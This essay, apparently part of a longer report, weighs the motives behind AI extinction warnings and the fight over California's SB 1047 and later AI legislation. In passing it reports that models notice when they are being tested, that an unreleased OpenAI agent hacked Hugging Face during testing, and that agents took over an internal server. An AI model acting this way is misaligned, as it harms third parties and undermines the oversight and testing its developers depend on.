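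Coxon's complaint was narrower than the headlines suggested. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it was under, but not fake. He said researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He thought private companies should not be making this decision alone. He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he feared it would have to cut corners later.

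Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Anthropic's employees must stay six months before they own any of their shares, and that Coxon left after four. He could have waited two more months and left with shares in a company worth $965 billion that was preparing to sell stock to the public. He still owned shares in OpenAI, and he became famous overnight. Neither fact explains his conduct very well, because the limits he seemed to want would probably make the OpenAI shares worth less, and he said he was leaving the industry.

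So Coxon probably meant what he said. That doesn't show how many of his colleagues agreed with him, because the most frightened employees are the most likely to resign. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on giving AI the goals its makers intend), provided some evidence of agreement soon afterwards when he wrote that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

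Hubinger kept his job, so he gave up much less than Coxon did by speaking out. But as Newton notes, Hubinger had posted such warnings for years, and he gave a similar one in a 2022 talk, before Claude existed and before Anthropic had a share sale to promote. It would also be odd to promote shares by telling investors that Anthropic cannot yet fix the worst defect its product might have.

Hinton had cited his own resignation three years earlier, when Ng blamed large technology companies for the fear of AI. Hinton called this a conspiracy theory and said one fact did not fit it: "I left Google so that I could speak freely about the existential threat." This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the companies invented the fear. It is a weaker reply to what Ng told the senators a few weeks later, when he accepted that some of the people giving warnings are sincere. Hinton was also 75 when he left,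 and it is easier to give up a salary at that age than to give up shares at 27.

The chief executives reacted within days. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a software developer's blog, reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Amodei then called for "pacing at the frontier", meaning slower development of the most capable models. *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because of worries about safety. Postponing a share sale means forgoing a great deal of money, so this could be the costliest signal of all. But the motive is unclear, because AI stocks fell that month and a company may postpone a sale in a falling market whatever it thinks about extinction.

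### The accusations of September

Ng told Bloomberg TV on 17 September that the warnings were "much more science fiction than science" and that the industry was stoking fear to gain publicity and influence regulation, as it had done earlier in the boom. He knows both chief executives, having taught Altman at Stanford and worked with Amodei. According to Constantin, The Next Web's reporting on the wave of resignation posts found people imitating one another and no sign of coordination.

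The researcher Parker Thayer made a more specific accusation. He found that accounts of people who expect an AI catastrophe had spread Coxon's post in its first minutes, and he said some of them belonged to the same funding networks as the AI companies. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) describes two of these networks. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and Jaan Tallinn helps fund the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Both men have invested in Anthropic. Thayer also found it suspicious that Coxon spoke out so soon after Bernie Sanders and a colleague in the House had proposed a ban on superintelligence. Musk agreed with him and called the episode a long-prepared "psy op".

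The financial ties are real and worth knowing about, but the early reposts prove little, because people who have worried about AI for years would share such a post at once without being asked. Thayer also called the thread the start of an operation to help Democrats "regulate AI into oblivion", but if Democrats did that, Moskovitz and Tallinn would lose their investment in Anthropic. Other critics think the aim is mild regulation that protects the leading companies, and it makes no sense for the same people to fund both.

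Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, told CBS that there was "a 0% chance" of the world ending in 2030. He considered worries about AI safety legitimate, but said the people predicting the end of the world made no sense to him, "so they must be doing it for ulterior reasons". In the same answer he admitted that he did not know what their motives were. His inference that they had ulterior reasons is weak, since sincere people often fail to make sense to one another.

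Huang did hint at one motive when he said the companies were really asking for relief from existing laws, according to *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026). He probably meant antitrust law, which can forbid rivals to agree to limit what they produce. That is a fair concern, because an agreement to slow down for safety could look much like an agreement to keep prices high. Outside inspection would help tell the two apart, and Amodei's proposals included independent evaluators.

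Three days later, the New York Times podcaster Ezra Klein asked Huang about Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI causes societal collapse. Huang replied that it was "not grounded on science". Hinton had already said much the same in August, when he told CNN that such estimates amount to a "wild guess", as *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) points out. But Huang's own estimate of zero is far more precise and has no better scientific basis.

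David Karpf, who writes about technology and politics, was almost alone among the critics in accepting that the warnings were sincere. After Coxon's post, he wrote in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (Karpf, 2026) that "These guys do believe what they are saying," but he saw no reason for anyone else to believe them. He argued that practically everyone in AI safety belongs to the Rationalist community, a movement that grew around Yudkowsky's writing. Karpf exaggerates how closely the two overlap, but he is right that people who learned a belief from the same few writers should not be counted as independent witnesses.

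### Companies that warn and keep building

The best evidence for the charge is what the companies do after giving a warning. Anthropic's chief executive agreed with most of what Coxon said and then published a plan to go on building. In June 2026 the company had also limited the use of its model to build rival systems, and Ng criticised it for this. The limit does hold competitors back, which shows that Anthropic has the kind of interest Ng describes. It is much weaker evidence that the warnings are a pretext, because a company would want the same limit whether or not it believed them.

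In The New York Times on 5 December, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci applied the charge to a more recent case, and Parekh (2026) summarises her argument in *AI*. On the morning of 30 November, a rumour was spreading that unreleased AI research had broken RSA, the encryption behind much of online banking. Before the research was public, Amodei called for more regulation of the most capable AI, and Anthropic's shares jumped. The company said nothing about the rumour until that evening, when it released a paper about a possible weakness in a method designed for future use. Tufekci argues that Anthropic could have ended the panic with a single post, and that the companies profit from such panics, though she does not claim to know that they plan them.

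Researchers often keep results secret until an agreed hour, which may explain why the paper came out late, but not why nobody denied the rumour about RSA. Still, the wider worry about encryption had some basis. On the day Tufekci's essay appeared, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and saw no immediate threat to the public. The Record reported that month that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery was valid and affected algorithms now in use, though a company can still profit from a justified alarm.

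Tufekci also asks why the leading companies don't slow down, given that they are the frontier. They usually answer that each would prefer everyone to slow down, but that any company stopping alone would hand the lead to a less careful competitor. If they believe this, it makes sense for them to keep building while asking for a law that binds everyone. But a company that wanted only to look responsible would do the same, so we can't tell from this behaviour whether a company is sincere. Coxon accepts that the pressure is real, but said the fear of OpenAI and of China sometimes felt excessive and helped to justify pushing ahead.

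A better sign is how much a company will give up voluntarily. According to Tufekci, Anthropic chose to slow down for six weeks and wanted the law to impose a delay of 60 to 90 days on everyone. Its own delay was therefore about half to 70 percent as long as the one it was asking for. That is more than a token delay, but less than one might expect from people who think human survival is at stake.

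A law could also help or hurt the leading companies, depending on whom it binds. A law that delayed only the most capable models would give other companies time to catch up, while one that delayed everyone would preserve the leaders' positions. Parekh, who mostly sides with Tufekci, thinks the burden would fall hardest on open-source developers and others behind the leaders. By late September, a campaign for federal regulation had made little headway with the White House, and President Trump had rejected calls for more regulation.

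### The sceptics' own investments

Andreessen's advice to judge worried AI builders by their actions is awkward when applied to the people who tell the public not to worry.

| Who | What he says | What he owns or sells | Does the claim suit his interests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ng | Companies hype the fear of extinction | AI courses, and a fund that invests in companies applying AI | Mostly |
| Andreessen | Machines have no goals, and some of the alarm is self-interested | Stakes in many AI startups | Yes |
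| Huang | There is no chance of the world ending in 2030 | Chips that AI companies buy | Yes |
| Musk | The alarm over Coxon is a "psy op" | A competitor of OpenAI and Anthropic | Probably |
| Marcus | Extinction is unlikely, but today's AI is dangerous | A newsletter, and a reputation as a critic of language models | Partly |
| Amodei | Development at the frontier should slow down | A stake in Anthropic | It depends on the rule |

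Huang has the most direct interest, because every delayed model could mean fewer orders for Nvidia, the most valuable company in the world. Ng's interest is more mixed. He accuses the leading laboratories of stoking fear, but he joined Amazon's board in 2024, and Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, one of those laboratories. Musk signed the pause letter and called for slower development in the same month that he dismissed the alarm, so his business interests don't predict his opinions very well.

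Yandle's bootleggers profited from a ban, but sellers can also profit from the absence of one. Companies that sell dangerous products usually protect them by denying the danger, as tobacco companies did for decades, and rarely announce that their own product might kill everybody. This makes ordinary self-interest a weaker explanation for the AI companies' warnings and a stronger one for an investor's reassurance.

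Newton handles his conflict of interest well. He opens his column on Coxon by disclosing that his fiancé works at Anthropic, and he concedes that people can reasonably accuse AI companies of marketing, shifting blame and seeking regulatory capture. Readers therefore know about his interest and can allow for it when they weigh his judgement.

### What a motive can show

Suppose a reader thinks AI has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and then hears a chief executive warn of one. If the executive would have given the warning whether or not the danger was real, it is not evidence, and the reader should stay at 5 percent. If he was twice as likely to give it if the danger was real, the reader should move to about 9.5 percent. Self-interest can make a warning uninformative, but it gives the reader no reason to go below 5 percent. Alcohol damaged people's livers even though Yandle's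 bootleggers profited from bans on it.

Giving up money makes a speaker more credible, but only about things he is in a position to know. Coxon could report what his colleagues believed, and that models notice when researchers are testing them, which he called "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". He had no special knowledge of what a superintelligence would do. His resignation is therefore strong evidence that the fear is not a marketing invention, but much weaker evidence that the fear is correct.

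Motives matter most when listeners can't check a claim. Anyone can examine Andreessen's argument that a machine has no goals because it isn't alive, and his investments in startups don't make that argument better or worse. Outsiders can't examine the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment, so the company's interest in appearing to be ahead is relevant there. The probabilities given by Hubinger (10 percent), Ng (one in ten million) and Huang (zero) are also hard to check because they rest largely on personal judgement. It is fair to trust each of them less because of what the speaker stands to gain.

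A reader who distrusts them all can turn to people with less money at stake. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38 percent. The median published researcher put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of control at 5 percent, though some of those researchers work for AI companies. Both estimates are lower than Hubinger's, but even the superforecasters' is about 38,000 times Ng's.

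## California's SB 1047 and what each position means for regulation

Ng, Andreessen and Marcus all think people exaggerate the danger of extinction, but they took different sides in 2024 over Senate Bill 1047, which California's legislature passed and which was meant to stop the most expensive AI models from causing catastrophes. Ng campaigned against the bill and Andreessen's firm lobbied against it, while Marcus thought it should be stronger. The bill dealt with harms far smaller than extinction, so someone who dismissed the risk of extinction could still see a need for it.

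### What the bill required

The final text of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024) applied to a model only if its training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. The smallest computing cluster that the bill regulated could do 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, so it would need about twelve days at full speed to do 10<sup>26</sup>. The bill also applied to anyone who fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on new data) if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and cost more than $10 million.

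The aim was to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Another was damage on the same scale by a model acting with little supervision, if its conduct would be a serious crime in a person. A developer's duties came in three stages:

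1. **Before training,** it had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and publish a safety plan that included tests for critical harms.
2. **Before releasing the model, or using it for anything except training and testing,** it had to assess the danger and take reasonable care to prevent it. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not go ahead.
3. **Afterwards,** it had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. It also could not punish employees who reported dangers.

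A first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could bring a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model. For a model that cost $100 million to train, that would be $10 million, a fiftieth of the $500 million in damage that the bill set as the threshold for critical harm. The attorney general could also seek damages.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

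### Ng's comparison with electric motors

Ng had explained the principle behind his opposition in a 2023 statement to the US Senate. An electric motor is a technology, he said, and a blender or an electric car is an application of it. Regulators can list what might go wrong with a blender and write rules to prevent it, but they can't sensibly do this for a motor because it has too many uses. He thought singling out large AI models for regulation made no more sense than singling out high-horsepower motors. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either can run the machinery in a laboratory that makes biological weapons. Similarly, a small model can give bad medical advice as easily as a large one.

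Ng did want some regulation to make medical devices safe and lending software fair, with stricter rules for applications that reach more people. A chatbot with 100 million users would have to disclose much more than a research project with 100 users.

In August 2024, Andrew Ng criticized SB 1047 in TIME by comparing AI models to motors. He wrote that a motor manufacturer would be in an impossible position if the law made it liable whenever someone put its motor in a bomb. He preferred laws against particular uses, and praised the US Senate for passing a bill against nonconsensual sexual deepfakes.

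The final bill required developers to take reasonable care. It did not require them to guarantee how people would use a model, which Ng was right to say no developer can do. It also excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, told Marcus that AI developers, like everyone else, already owe a duty of reasonable care under existing law.

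Ng's worry about open-source models was better founded. Once a company has let people download a model, it can't recall it or stop them from removing the safeguards. The bill required a shutdown switch only for copies that the developer still controlled, and Bengio (2024) defended this exception as a way to let open-source developers comply. But the duty of reasonable care also covered many modified copies. A careful lawyer might well have advised Meta, which gave its Llama models away, to stop releasing the largest ones. Whether that would have been a loss depends on how dangerous the largest models are, and Ng thought the danger was hypothetical.

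He had told the senators why he doubted one of the main fears behind the bill, that AI would help people make biological weapons. ChatGPT can give good advice on winning an Olympic medal, he said, but winning one remains very hard, and so does the laboratory work behind a weapon. He also suggested watching for a warning sign, which is that drug companies will probably be using AI to produce many cures quickly and cheaply before terrorists can use it to make dangerous organisms cheaply. This sign is useful but may come late, because companies must prove in trials that take years that a cure is safe and effective, while a weapon doesn't have to pass any trials.

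### Andreessen Horowitz's campaign

Andreessen Horowitz set up a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. In a letter to Scott Wiener, the state senator who introduced the bill, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that it would burden startups, help China catch up and punish developers for harms that were already illegal. The firm also objected that the bill regulated companies before they had a product on the market. It argued that American companies had succeeded because they were free to research and publish first, and met regulators only when they sold something to consumers.

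The letter predicted that the thresholds would soon catch many startups. It recalled American export controls from the 1990s on "supercomputers" less powerful than a modern phone, and noted that the computation used to train AI models was growing by a factor of 4.1 a year. At that rate, developers using 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would pass 10<sup>26</sup> in about ten months. But the bill only covered models that also cost more than $100 million to train, so cheaper computing would have exempted some of them. If prices halved, a model that had cost $150 million to train would cost $75 million and be exempt.

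The firm answered that several of its startups had raised well over $100 million to train models. But the bill counted what a company spent on a single model rather than the total it raised, and a company that can spend $100 million on one training run can also afford an auditor.

The firm also objected that the bill made developers certify their safety statements under penalty of perjury and set no minimum cost for fine-tuning. Legislators changed both later in August. Brookings (2024) found that opponents had misrepresented the bill throughout, including on perjury and the "kill switch". For example, a letter from startup founders claimed that developers could go to jail just for failing to foresee misuse, but the perjury clause had applied to developers who lied about their models.

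### Why Marcus supported it

In *The misguided backlash against California's SB-1047*, Marcus answered Ng with a different comparison, to explosives. They also have good and bad uses, he wrote, but governments regulate how companies make them, who may buy them and what sellers must report. He accused Ng of being happy for society to pay for half a billion dollars of damage, and asked which requirement would stifle developers. Several large companies had already promised President Biden that they would test their models.

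Explosives and motors are both extreme comparisons. Most uses of a language model are closer to running a blender than to blasting rock, so rules as strict as those for explosives would be absurd for most models. But the example of explosives shows that governments sometimes regulate a general-purpose product before anyone has chosen a use for it, when one misuse could kill many people and catching the culprit afterwards would not be enough.

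Marcus kept supporting the bill after legislators weakened it in August. In *Why California’s AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, he complained that the state could now use it only after something very bad had happened. He exaggerated slightly, since the final text also allowed penalties for a violation that posed an imminent threat. He hoped the bill would at least make companies think harder, and he valued its protection for whistleblowers.

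He also thought the bill was too narrow. It did nothing about bias, disinformation or defamation, and he feared that legislators would pass it and think they had dealt with AI. The mediocre AI that had worried him in 2023 could come from any company, but SB 1047 covered only the most expensive models. His support is good evidence that someone can think extinction unlikely and still support a law on catastrophic risk.

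### Dangers that arise before there is an application

Ng told the senators that a system in a company's data centre, which engineers can test but customers cannot use, is still technology, "essentially a piece of math". In his view, it becomes an application when engineers build a product with it.

By this definition, the unreleased prototype that did most of the hacking at Hugging Face was technology, so there was no product to regulate. Ng's tiers would not have helped either, because a model with no customers has no reach. The comparison with a motor fails here because an AI agent, unlike a motor on a workbench, can break into another company's computers while it is being tested.

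The bill's first stage dealt with this problem, because its duties began before training. Its strictest rule, the ban on going ahead despite an unreasonable risk, would probably not have applied, since it exempted training and "reasonable evaluation". OpenAI would still have needed a safety plan that covered testing. The duty to report incidents might have mattered too. On 5 July 2026, OpenAI found that its agents had taken control of an internal server. If the bill had covered the prototype and this had counted as a safety incident, OpenAI would have had to report it to the attorney general by 8 July, five days before the attack on Hugging Face ended, though a report alone would not have stopped the tests.

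Misuse can also begin before release, if someone steals a model's weights. And a company could use a model for months to speed up its own AI research without selling it. Many people expect superintelligence to arrive this way.

Ng's distinction works much better for the harms he usually has in mind. A bank that lends unfairly does so through an application, whatever model it uses, and a banking regulator will understand the problem better than an AI regulator would. A government can regulate both applications and models. The European Union's AI Act covers high-risk uses and also, as recital 110 explains, the systemic risks of the models themselves.

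### Whether computation measures danger

Newsom (2024) gave the thresholds as a main reason for his veto. He wrote that the bill could give people a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones it covered, or more so. He also objected that it ignored whether anyone was using a model for critical decisions or in a risky setting. This objection was close to Ng's view, but Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, a safety law has to cover more models, whereas Ng wanted it to cover none.

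Later evidence supports Ng and Newsom on the thresholds. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including some that advanced the frontier. SB 1047 would therefore have exempted most of Anthropic's models that year. For Anthropic, the threshold would have covered too few models, rather than too many as Andreessen Horowitz had predicted.

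The bill's drafters expected the figure to go out of date, so they required a state agency to revise it every year, starting by January 2027. That would have been too late for the models of 2026. The agency also could not change the $100 million minimum, so a dangerous model that cost $80 million would have stayed exempt.

The amount of computation used to train a model is a poor measure of how dangerous the model is, but it is useful for deciding which models need a closer look. Developers plan that amount before training starts, when there is no model to test yet.

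Developers are now looking for something better. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. A company would cross each limit only once it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but saw drawbacks. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn, among other things, to write code and solve scientific problems, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in what they can do.

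### Who fought the bill

SB 1047 is a good test of the charge that large companies stoke fear to get laws that keep out competitors. If these companies wanted such a law, they had a chance to support one in California, where many of them are based.

| Who | Role | Position on SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Leading developer | Against |
| Meta | Leading developer that gave its models away | Against |
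| OpenAI | Leading developer | Against; wanted federal rules instead |
| Anthropic | Leading developer | Did not support the early version; came round, with doubts, after amendments |
| Elon Musk | Owner of xAI, a newer developer | For |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Investor in startups | Against |
| Y Combinator and more than 130 founders | Startups and a firm that funds them | Against |

Startups and their investors behaved as Ng and Andreessen would expect, but the leading developers mostly did not. Several of the companies Ng had accused opposed the bill, as he did. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reports that Google told lawmakers the bill would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI. The Nation (2024) found in mid-August that no major AI company supported it. According to Communications of the ACM, Google,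 Meta and OpenAI shared Ng's complaint that the bill regulated model development instead of harmful uses.

The theory could still be right in two ways. First, the companies may have wanted a different law. OpenAI (2024) wrote that it supported federal regulation and thought national security was a matter for Washington. That argument is reasonable, but a company that expected Congress to do nothing might also make it. Second, companies can gain by weakening a law as well as by strengthening it. In an earlier letter, Anthropic had declined to support the bill and proposed substantial changes, including removing a planned new regulator. By 21 August legislators had adopted many of its amendments, and Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain.

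Anthropic influenced the bill, but its amendments don't fit the charge that it wanted to shut out newcomers, because getting rid of a regulator helps them too. Musk's support for the bill doesn't fit the charge either. Fortune (2024) reports that he called the decision "a tough call" and backed the bill because of the risk to the public, although he owned a company that would probably have had to obey it. The companies' conduct looks more like the dislike of liability found in most industries.

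### The laws that followed

In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a weaker successor also written by Wiener. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which exempts most startups from them. The law kept the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which Anthropic's models have since shown to be a poor guide. Amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Anthropic supported SB 53, while industry groups including the Chamber of Progress opposed it.

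Andreessen's firm had meanwhile moved from lobbying to funding election campaigns. In August 2025 it helped launch Leading the Future, a group of political committees with more than $100 million to spend on candidates who favour light regulation of AI. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, was another backer. That a startup investor and a laboratory's president funded the same campaign against strict rules counts against the view that the laboratories want such rules to keep startups out.

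The federal government has since gone further than SB 1047 in controlling model releases. The bill would have left the decision to release a model with its developer and held the developer responsible afterwards. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order says that it creates no licensing requirement. But that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. Moriarty reports that Marcus considers the White House's approach insufficient.

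In early December 2026, Congress was considering three serious bills on frontier AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The FRONTIER Act had changed on this point. In July, its sponsors had promised to replace a patchwork of state rules with uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

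Anthropic had circulated its own draft, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make stopping a dangerous release legally harder. The draft is better evidence of self-interest than anything Anthropic did over SB 1047, but the interest it suggests is in avoiding strict rules.

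All three bills in Congress conflict with Ng's principle, because they regulate models as well as their uses. They differ in how well they address dangerous tests. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI never meant to release the prototype. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Under this bill, evaluators might have objected when OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July, and Hugging Face would have had a clear claim for its losses.
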